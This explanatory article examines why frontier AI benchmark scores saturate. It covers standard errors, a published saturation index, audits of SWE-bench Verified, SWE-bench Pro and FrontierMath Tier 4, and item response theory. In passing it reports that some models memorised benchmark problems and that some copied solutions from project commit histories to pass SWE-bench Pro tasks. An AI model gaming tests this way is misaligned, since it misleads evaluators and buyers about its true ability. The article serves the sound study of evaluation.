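# Benchmark saturation and the measurement of newly possible tasks in frontier AI models

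## How AI models are scored, and why a better model can look the same

Developers and their customers compare large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, mainly using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it usually gives each model one percentage. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, often score so close together on well-known benchmarks that the percentages are little help in choosing between them. Yet some experienced users report that the newest models can do work that models couldn't do a few months earlier.

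The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes, in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, a weekend he spent with a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. He used it for ordinary production work on a new version of sqlite-utils, his software for handling databases. Over two days the model did most of the work in 20 sets of changes, which touched 39 files, added 2,022 lines and removed 1,173. His access ran out on Sunday evening with a few issues still open, so he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and cheaper Anthropic model, and kept working at the same pace.

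Willison thought the new model was excellent, but he could not say with confidence that the work he had given it had shown a difference between the two models. He did not conclude from this that they were equal. He had once kept a collection of tasks that the best models could not quite do, but newer models had since solved almost all of them. By contrast, he noted that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, could produce usable infographics, while earlier models' attempts had been laughable.

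Six weeks later, on 4 January, his view had shifted. Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed "an invisible capability line" that brought many much harder coding problems within reach. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), published in May, added that this had taken a little while to become clear. None of these posts reports a controlled comparison, so they cannot settle which impression was more accurate. Both may be right, since a stronger model had little room to do better on the changes to sqlite-utils if Sonnet 4.5 could already handle them.

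### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a set of items, each a single task or question, and one attempt at an item is a trial. SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming benchmark, takes its items from bugs that users reported in popular Python projects. A grader, in this case a program, decides whether the model has passed. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. The score is the share of items that the model passes.

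Models do not give the same answer every time, so each item has a success rate, the probability that the model completes it in one attempt under stated conditions. A model with a 75% success rate on an item passes all three of three attempts 42% of the time and at least one of them 98% of the time. To interpret a reported percentage, readers need to know how many attempts the testers allowed and how they combined the results.

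A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory during a test. Anthropic calls this the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness that runs and grades the whole test, and points out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating the model and harness together. The machines that run the test can also affect the score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a published score of 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, as Willison noted at the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports 56.7% for Gemini 3 with the Terminus-2 harness, and attributes the rise to a hosting environment with fewer infrastructure failures. The score rose 2.5 points without any change to the model, which is more than the gap between many rivals.

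### How much of a gap is noise

A score is an estimate. The items in a benchmark stand for a larger population of similar tasks that its authors could have chosen, and another selection would have given a somewhat different percentage. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds his statistics on this assumption. If a model passes a share s of n independent items, with one trial each, the standard error of the score is

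SE = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole population of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score. In Miller's example, an invented model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics items with a standard error of 0.7 points, which gives an interval from about 64.2% to 66.8%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

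When two scores come from separate sets of items, the standard error of their difference is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own SWE-bench Verified scores for the two models from Willison's weekend: 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark has 500 items, so the 3.7-point gap is 18 or 19 items. The standard error is about 1.8 points for Opus 4.5's score, 1.9 for Sonnet 4.5's, and 2.6 for the difference. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's lead therefore runs from −1.3 to +8.7 points, which includes zero.

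This is too pessimistic, because both models worked on the same items and models tend to agree on which items are hard. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item, which removes the noise that the models share. If the item scores had a correlation of 0.5, a value he uses for illustration, the standard error would fall to 1.8 points and the interval would run from just above zero to about 7.3. Anthropic also averaged its results over five trials, which reduces the error further, but we can't calculate by how much from the two percentages alone. Opus 4.5 was probably ahead on tasks of this kind, but we can't tell from the published scores whether the margin was large enough for a programmer to notice.

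Some other benchmarks have larger standard errors than their size suggests because they contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller found that accounting for this grouping could triple the standard error. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for such calculations, a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand items.

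How much of this uncertainty matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the exact questions, which buyers rarely care about, while the evidence for a difference on similar questions remains weak.

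### Ceiling and floor

Adding test items reduces noise but helps little if their difficulty is wrong. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that cooperate on measuring advanced AI, warns in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models. A test shows little difference between models of different ability at its ceiling, the range of scores where models solve nearly every item, and at its floor, where they solve almost none.

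The same proportional drop in errors is harder to detect when scores are near the ceiling. Suppose a new model fails half as often as the old one on a benchmark of 500 items. If the old model scored 90%, the new one scores 95%, and the gap is three standard errors by the formula for separate samples. If the old model scored 98%, the new one scores 99%, and the gap is only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

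A benchmark on which models start with scores at or near zero can miss the first signs of a new ability. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 50 very hard items, and gets one trial per item, it will solve none of them in about 61% of runs. Its score in those runs will be the same as that of a model with no chance of solving any.

Faulty test items make both very high and very low scores harder to interpret. On τ2-bench, where models play customer service agents, one item expects the model to refuse a change to a cheap airline ticket. Opus 4.5 noticed that the airline's policy let the customer upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, and the grader marked this as a failure. A few such items are enough to keep the highest practical score below 100%. Anthropic also warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

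NAAIMES calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer usefully distinguishes between high-scoring models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation systematically.

### General capability

When people call one model "better" than another, they usually mean that it has more general capability, the broad ability that would explain why a model does well or badly across many different tasks, and not just that it passed more items. Nobody can observe this ability directly, and NAAIMES lists even "mathematical reasoning" among the abstract concepts that evaluators cannot measure directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of what they do instead. To find out whether a model can do mathematics, a researcher might give it 1,000 multiplications of three-digit numbers and count the correct answers. Whether the model can do mathematics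 must then be inferred from that count, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. The model may succeed through a shortcut that works only on this kind of item, or fail because of something in the task unrelated to multiplication.

Statistical methods can make it more rigorous to infer capability from test results. NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 LLMs on three benchmarks, using the pattern of passes and failures to estimate both a hidden capability for each LLM and a difficulty for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Test authors who rely on their own sense of what is hard may therefore set questions at the wrong difficulty for the LLMs they want to compare.

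A common shortcut is the composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the firm Artificial Analysis, whose index is a weighted average of ten benchmarks, scored Opus 4.5 at 70, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro at 73. Willison recalled in May that most practitioners would have ranked Opus 4.5 first for the couple of months after those scores. They were thinking chiefly of programming, so their view need not contradict the index. But someone who read only the index would not have guessed that anything unusual had happened.

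### Three claims about the puzzle

One explanation for flat scores and enthusiastic users combines three claims. Each could be false while the others hold.

Tasks that are easy for AI models, however hard they are for people, no longer separate the best models. The blogger Sean Goedecke recalls that people could once trip up models by asking where a ball is after someone puts it in a box and the box in a pocket. Current models solve such puzzles, and he learns less about a model's strength from the trickier questions that still fool them. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were also close together in November 2025, before Opus 4.5 appeared. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9%, a spread of eight or nine items.

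*The gains lie in tasks that used to fail.* Anthropic reported that its testers found tasks "near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5" within reach of Opus 4.5. Anthropic was selling the model and the testers were its own staff, but independent programmers later said similar things. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whom Willison quotes, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. In May, Willison himself described a smaller change, from often working to mostly working, which is better reliability on tasks that were already possible. Both descriptions can be true. If a long job needs twenty steps to go right, and the steps succeed or fail independently, then raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 98% raises that of the job from about 1% to 67%. The same improvement can therefore look like better reliability to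 someone who tries short tasks and like a new ability to someone who tries long ones.

*Most tests contain few such tasks, or none.* Part of the reason is that automatic grading, as NAAIMES warns, creates pressure towards abilities that a machine can easily score. Martin Alderson, in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, thought that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed a threshold in the quality of its visual design, and he doubted that any standard test covers design taste. This is one user's judgement, and users disagree about design quality. Willison asked developers for examples of prompts that failed on a company's previous model and succeed on its new one, which would be easier to check. Anthropic's announcement mentioned near-impossible tasks but did not name them.

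Another, simpler explanation is that the new models may be only slightly better, in line with their scores, and the people who report a leap may be responding to novelty, to each other or to better harnesses. Willison credits the progress of late 2025 partly to training that paired the models with the companies' own coding harnesses. He also remembers that many programmers first tried the new agents at length over the December holidays.

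### Who relies on the measurements

Benchmark results have affected funding as well as reputations. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a long decline in funding, and that a neural network's success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped reverse it.

A company usually has to decide whether to switch models. At release, Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) and Sonnet 4.5 cost $15. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens, which would cut the output bill by 60%. A buyer who compared only the scores would have missed that saving, and neither the scores nor the saving would have told a buyer much about how the models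 handled harder tasks. Anthropic says that companies with their own tests can upgrade in days when a stronger model appears, while those without face weeks of testing. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes tool developers who see a composite score move by a few points and have no idea why.

Governments use the same kind of evidence for higher-stakes decisions. If officials or developers set safeguards according to what a model can do, they will leave a new ability without safeguards when a test misses it, and may hold back a harmless release when a test exaggerates an ability. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that regulators increasingly emphasise independent testing before deployment, and describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Hidden data makes it harder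 for a model to score well from memory, but if all the items are too easy, the best models will still get the same score.

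## What saturation is and what causes it

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling, the benchmark is in stagnation. Models that cluster at 50% may share a weakness that a new kind of model will overcome, and the benchmark will then separate models again. They give ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. If models cluster at 99%, there is no room left for their scores to separate again.

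This definition doesn't refer to human performance, because reliable human scores often don't exist and models that all outperform people may still differ from one another. It also doesn't set a passing mark, although some other definitions do. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models at working out what a user wants, calls a benchmark saturated once more than half of the models exceed 80% accuracy. On the SNIPS benchmark, 32 of them did. Such a rule suits a buyer who needs any competent model, but it can label a benchmark saturated while the best few models still have very different scores.

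Models can also saturate a benchmark without mastering the task. Their scores may bunch together because the test is too small to show real differences, or because its items cover only the easier part of the task. Contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, can cause saturation by raising every leading model's score towards the ceiling. It can also create a false gap between the scores of two equally capable models if only one of them has seen the answers.

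Developers often stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which several models had passed 90%, or on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. However, cost or marketing could equally explain a missing score.

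### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark's public leaderboard and compare the gap between the first and the fifth with the noise in the scores. Write s1 for the best score and s5 for the fifth, both as shares of 1, and n for the number of items. The calculation has four steps:

n_eff = √n

SE = √( ( s1 × (1 − s1) + s5 × (1 − s5) ) / n_eff )

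R = (s1 − s5) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

The first step replaces the number of items with a much smaller "effective" number. The second calculates the standard error of the difference between the two scores, using the formula for separate sets of items with the effective number in place of n. R is the gap between the scores divided by this standard error. The last step converts R into an index between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

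Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. The effective number of items is 20, so the standard error of the gap is 7.8 points and R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.39. The index is then about 0.86, which counts as highly saturated. With all 400 items, the standard error would be 1.7 points, R would be 1.72 and the index would be about 0.05, which counts as low. Yet the models are statistically alike in both calculations by the test Akhtar and colleagues use, which requires a gap of at most 1.96 standard errors.

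The index falls so far because exp(−R²) drops steeply as R grows. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, the best and the fifth would still be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average by chance, which gives an index of about 0.07. So with the full number of items, a benchmark would usually score as barely saturated even when its top five models had identical ability. The formula needs to allow for this, and in the example above the square root does so reasonably well.

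Akhtar and colleagues give a different reason for using the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would have such small standard errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. But the square root inflates the standard error more for larger benchmarks, by a factor of about 4.5 for 400 items and 10 for 10,000. A 10,000-item benchmark can therefore count as highly saturated when its first- and fifth-ranked models are almost six ordinary standard errors apart. Real noise is often larger than the simple formula gives, for instance when items come in related groups, but there is no obvious reason for the excess to grow with the size of the benchmark in this way.

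The table shows how much the choice matters for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. The first index is theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from the same scores using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with full n | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
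| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

Only LiveBench looks saturated under both choices. Akhtar and colleagues write that the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA exceeds the uncertainty, but their standard error for the gap is 8.6 points. The gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty only with the full number of items.

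They checked how sensitive the index is to their choices. With the full n, the 60 benchmarks in their study kept much the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks kept their band. Most that changed band moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

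Another problem is that Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. They sensibly don't assume that 100% is achievable, since many benchmarks contain faulty items. But their choice puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, so the formula doesn't check the second condition for saturation. Five models bunched at 30% can get the same high index as five bunched at 95%. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its top scores are only around 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as stagnant. Their count of saturated benchmarks therefore includes some that are stagnant by their own definition.

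*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) extends the index to seven writing benchmarks, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that scores assigned by a judge need a separate noise estimate.

### How common it is, and what goes with it

Akhtar and colleagues collected most of their benchmarks from 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept only text-based benchmarks with usable leaderboards. Of the 60 benchmarks in the final set, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Widely used benchmarks are probably overrepresented, so this share of nearly half is more representative of the tests that developers like to report than of benchmarks in general.

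In a statistical model that considered many properties together, a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but part of this association is built into the saturation index. Its formula includes the number of items, so if two benchmarks have the same top scores, the larger one gets a lower index. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about what causes saturation, though the advice to write larger tests still holds.

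In the study, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age could contribute to saturation because developers may tune their models against a familiar test for years, and its items have more time to leak into training data. However, the study compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it can't show that this exposure caused the older ones to saturate. Older benchmarks may have been easier from the start because they were written for weaker models.

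Several popular safeguards against saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but Akhtar and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the groups differed so much in age.

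Their most surprising claim is that keeping test items private does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could easily miss a real protective effect. Even if privacy made no difference, all four would escape high saturation about 7% of the time.

### SWE-bench and its successors

The history of SWE-bench shows how faulty items and contamination can combine. Many problems in the original 2023 benchmark were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and examines whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or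 flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one problem from the code-checking tool Pylint fails any solution without a function named get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one bug, but the tests cover three.

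If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. Faulty problems also make it harder to tell models apart below that ceiling. If one model solves 90% of the 418 sound problems, another solves 95%, and both fail the 82 faulty ones, they score 75.2% and 79.4% on the whole benchmark. That gap is about 1.6 standard errors by the formula for separate samples. On the sound problems alone, it would be 2.8 standard errors.

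Contamination makes a benchmark's ceiling even harder to determine, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the expected answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of Django that introduced the parameter. A model that programs equally well could fail the task without that information.

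OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both the description and the fix when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability, and stopped reporting scores on it.

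The evidence for contamination is strong, and OpenAI's own model was among those affected, so the company was not just discrediting a benchmark on which a rival led. Still, its conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the examples show that models have memorized some problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this adds to a score. Some of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% may still come from better programming ability.

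OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks are longer and more realistic and showed less contamination in OpenAI's probes. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the benchmark. A separate audit described on the same page judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

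A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks because some broken tasks can still be passed. That score means about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 passes must have come from tasks they considered broken. By the agents' count, the figure is at least 56. The engineers found that for 9.4% of the benchmark the main fault was a test so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also guess an unstated requirement. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports, some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Faulty items can thus push scores in either direction, so subtracting the broken share from 100% does not give the true ceiling.

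### The short life of FrontierMath Tier 4

A hard test can also become saturated because models learn to solve it. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath in response to earlier saturation in mathematics. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), recounts its history. Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians on original, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them in late 2024. As models improved, Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically spending weeks on research and condensing the result into a question whose answer a program could check.

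When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

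The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. AI models flagged suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them. The corrected version came out in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43.

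Corrections on this scale can change scores substantially. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's post and so not the strongest source, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. To gain that much from the corrections alone, the model would have had to solve nearly every corrected problem, so the two runs probably differed in other ways too. Scores also rose steeply within each version, from about 5% to 38% on the old one and from roughly 73% to 97.6% on the new one, so the corrections make the overall rise look larger but don't account for all of it.

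Contamination was a reasonable worry here too, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but leaked answers should have made the model do better on the problems OpenAI could see. The evidence for Astra is more limited. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

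Estimates of how high models could score also proved too low for later models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled repeated runs to see which problems at least one model of the time could solve. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would add little. The estimate was fair for the models of the time, but in June 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Better models and corrected answers had both raised the apparent limit. This can happen with any method that treats the best score so far as the ceiling.

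Whether Tier 4 is now saturated depends on the definition. Epoch says it is, because each problem has been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims the new model by itself "saturates" the test. Akhtar and colleagues consider a test saturated when several top models' scores are too close to separate, and the published scores are not that close. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83.0%, solved 34. Astra's lead of six problems is about 2.3 standard errors, so the test can still separate it from some recent models. The test is almost useless for comparing Astra with a better successor, which could solve only one more problem.

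### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is a valid test of a task, models that cluster near its maximum score can probably do that task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this and describe saturation as neutral in itself. A company whose work closely resembles a valid, saturated test can stop paying for the strongest model and choose one on price or speed. The benchmark can still show whether a new or cheaper model has lost an ability that earlier models had.

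This reading depends on the quality of the test, and Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, from wrong answers to contamination. They call saturation on an invalid benchmark the worst case, because it creates false confidence that models have a capability. SWE-bench Verified came close to this, since its high scores could have come from excellent programming, memorization or both, and a buyer could not tell which from the score alone.

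FrontierMath Tier 4 gives better grounds for optimism, since its problems were original, mathematicians checked the suspicious ones, and the available evidence on leaked answers is reassuring. But a near-perfect score shows only that Astra can answer difficult questions whose answers mathematicians already know and a program can check. Epoch has since moved on to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Astra scored 3% on a set of 68 of them.

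## How averages and composite indices treat a newly possible task

On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items, the best current model solves 147 of the 150 easy items, 24 of the 40 medium ones and none of the 10 hardest, which no earlier model has solved either. It scores 85.5%. A new model solves five of the 10 hardest items and matches the current one on the rest, so it scores 88.0%. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3.4 points. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't rule out that the models are equally good.

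Each item is worth half a point in the average whatever its difficulty, so the five items get no extra weight. Even a model that solved all 10 hard items would score only 90.5%, about 1.5 standard errors above the old model. If the benchmark were one of ten equally weighted benchmarks in a composite index, the new model's gain would raise the index by a quarter of a point.

Another model that solves five more of the middling items also scores 88.0%. It is more reliable than the old model at tasks the old model could often do, whereas the new model may have gained an ability. A third model could solve the same five hard items as the new model but fail five easy ones that the old model solved, which would leave its score at the old model's 85.5%. The table shows where each model's results differ from the old model's.

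| Model | Easy items (150) | Middling items (40) | Hard items (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | no change | no change | 5 newly solved | 88.0% |
| Rival | no change | 5 newly solved | no change | 88.0% |
| Third model | 5 newly failed | no change | 5 newly solved | 85.5% |

### What item-level results add

With results for each item, an analyst can also compare the old and new models more precisely. The two models agree on 195 items, so subtracting their scores item by item, as Miller recommends, cuts the standard error from 3.4 points to 1.1. The gain is then about 2.3 standard errors. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the formula works best when many results differ and here only five do. If each changed result were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16.

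*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models with identical accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of items. On a 200-item benchmark, two models with the same score would differ on 32 to 132 items. Outsiders often can't check this, because many evaluators publish only totals and a large set of new runs can cost about $40,000. Krsteski and colleagues therefore collected 923,158 records covering 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks.

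They use these records to track progress on individual tasks. They take the highest success rate on each task among all systems available by a given quarter, then average these rates within each benchmark. A task that becomes possible raises this average even if the model that solved it got worse at something else. However, the highest of many noisy success rates tends to be too high, so the average does too.

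Grading rules can also make gradual progress look sudden. Some benchmarks attach many checks to each task and count the task as solved only if every check passes. HarveyAI-Lab, a test of legal work, has about 60 checks per task. Small gains on each check multiply, as with the twenty-step job described earlier. If the checks were independent, raising the pass rate on each from 95% to 99% would raise the share of tasks solved from about 5% to 55%. Only the results of the individual checks would show how small the improvement was.

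### Why five out of ten is thin evidence

If each model attempted each item only once, five successes in 10 attempts are compatible with an average success rate from 19% to 81%, and zero successes in 10 are compatible with any rate up to 31%. The old model may therefore already have been able to solve some of these items at a low rate.

The difference between the models is harder to attribute to chance. If they were equally good and had five successes between them, all five would go to the same model only about 3% of the time. But this calculation assumes that nobody chose the items by looking at the results. These 10 items were grouped because earlier models failed them, which selects for bad luck as well as difficulty. If the old model had a 20% chance on each item, it would solve two on average in a second run without having improved. With a 30% chance, it would solve five or more in 15%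 of such runs.

Repeated runs help with both problems. If the old model failed all 20 fresh attempts at each item, its average success rate on the group would almost certainly be below 2%. Repetition would also show whether the new model solves five of the items every time and the others never, or solves each of the 10 about half the time. A single run can give five out of 10 in either case. More runs don't make the sample of tasks any larger, though, so if the five solved items all depend on one technique, they are still evidence of only one new ability.

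### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, replaces the plain average with an estimate of each test taker's ability and of how each item behaves. The version described here gives every item a difficulty and a slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the success rate, θ is the model's capability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale and a is the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the success rate is 50%. As capability rises, the success rate follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. A larger slope makes the middle steeper.

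The same equation can be written with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a(θ − b)

Each extra unit of capability adds the slope, *a*, to the log-odds of success. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time. Near the ceiling, another unit raises the success rate much less, from 99% to 99.6%. A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that best fit the observed passes and failures.

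Item information measures how much one result on an item narrows down a model's capability. It is the square of the curve's steepness, which is a × p × (1 − p), divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is p × (1 − p):

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

For an item with a slope of 1, the information is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. About 25 items that a model almost always passes or almost always fails therefore provide as much information as one that it passes half the time. The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the capability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

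Suppose every slope in the 200-item benchmark is 1, and the old model's success rates are 98% on the 150 easy items, 60% on the 40 middling ones and 1% on the 10 hard ones. The easy items then provide 2.9 units of information, the middling ones 9.6 and the hard ones 0.1. For a model that solves half of the hard items, those 10 would provide 2.5 units, about a sixth of the total. Dropping them because they didn't help to compare existing models would remove the items best able to show the new ability.

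In item response theory, however, a pass on a hard item counts no more than a pass on an easy item with the same slope. When all slopes are equal, the best estimate of capability is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, so the new model and the rival, with 176 passes each, get the same estimate. When slopes differ, a pass on a steeper item counts for more.

With the success rates above, the estimate for both models is about 0.4 units higher than the old model's, roughly one standard error of the difference. At that level, the curve predicts about 28 passes on the middling items, a one-in-seven chance of solving at least one hard item, and about a one-in-five-million chance of solving five or more. An analyst who compared expected and actual results item by item would therefore easily see the new ability, but the capability estimate alone would not show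 it.

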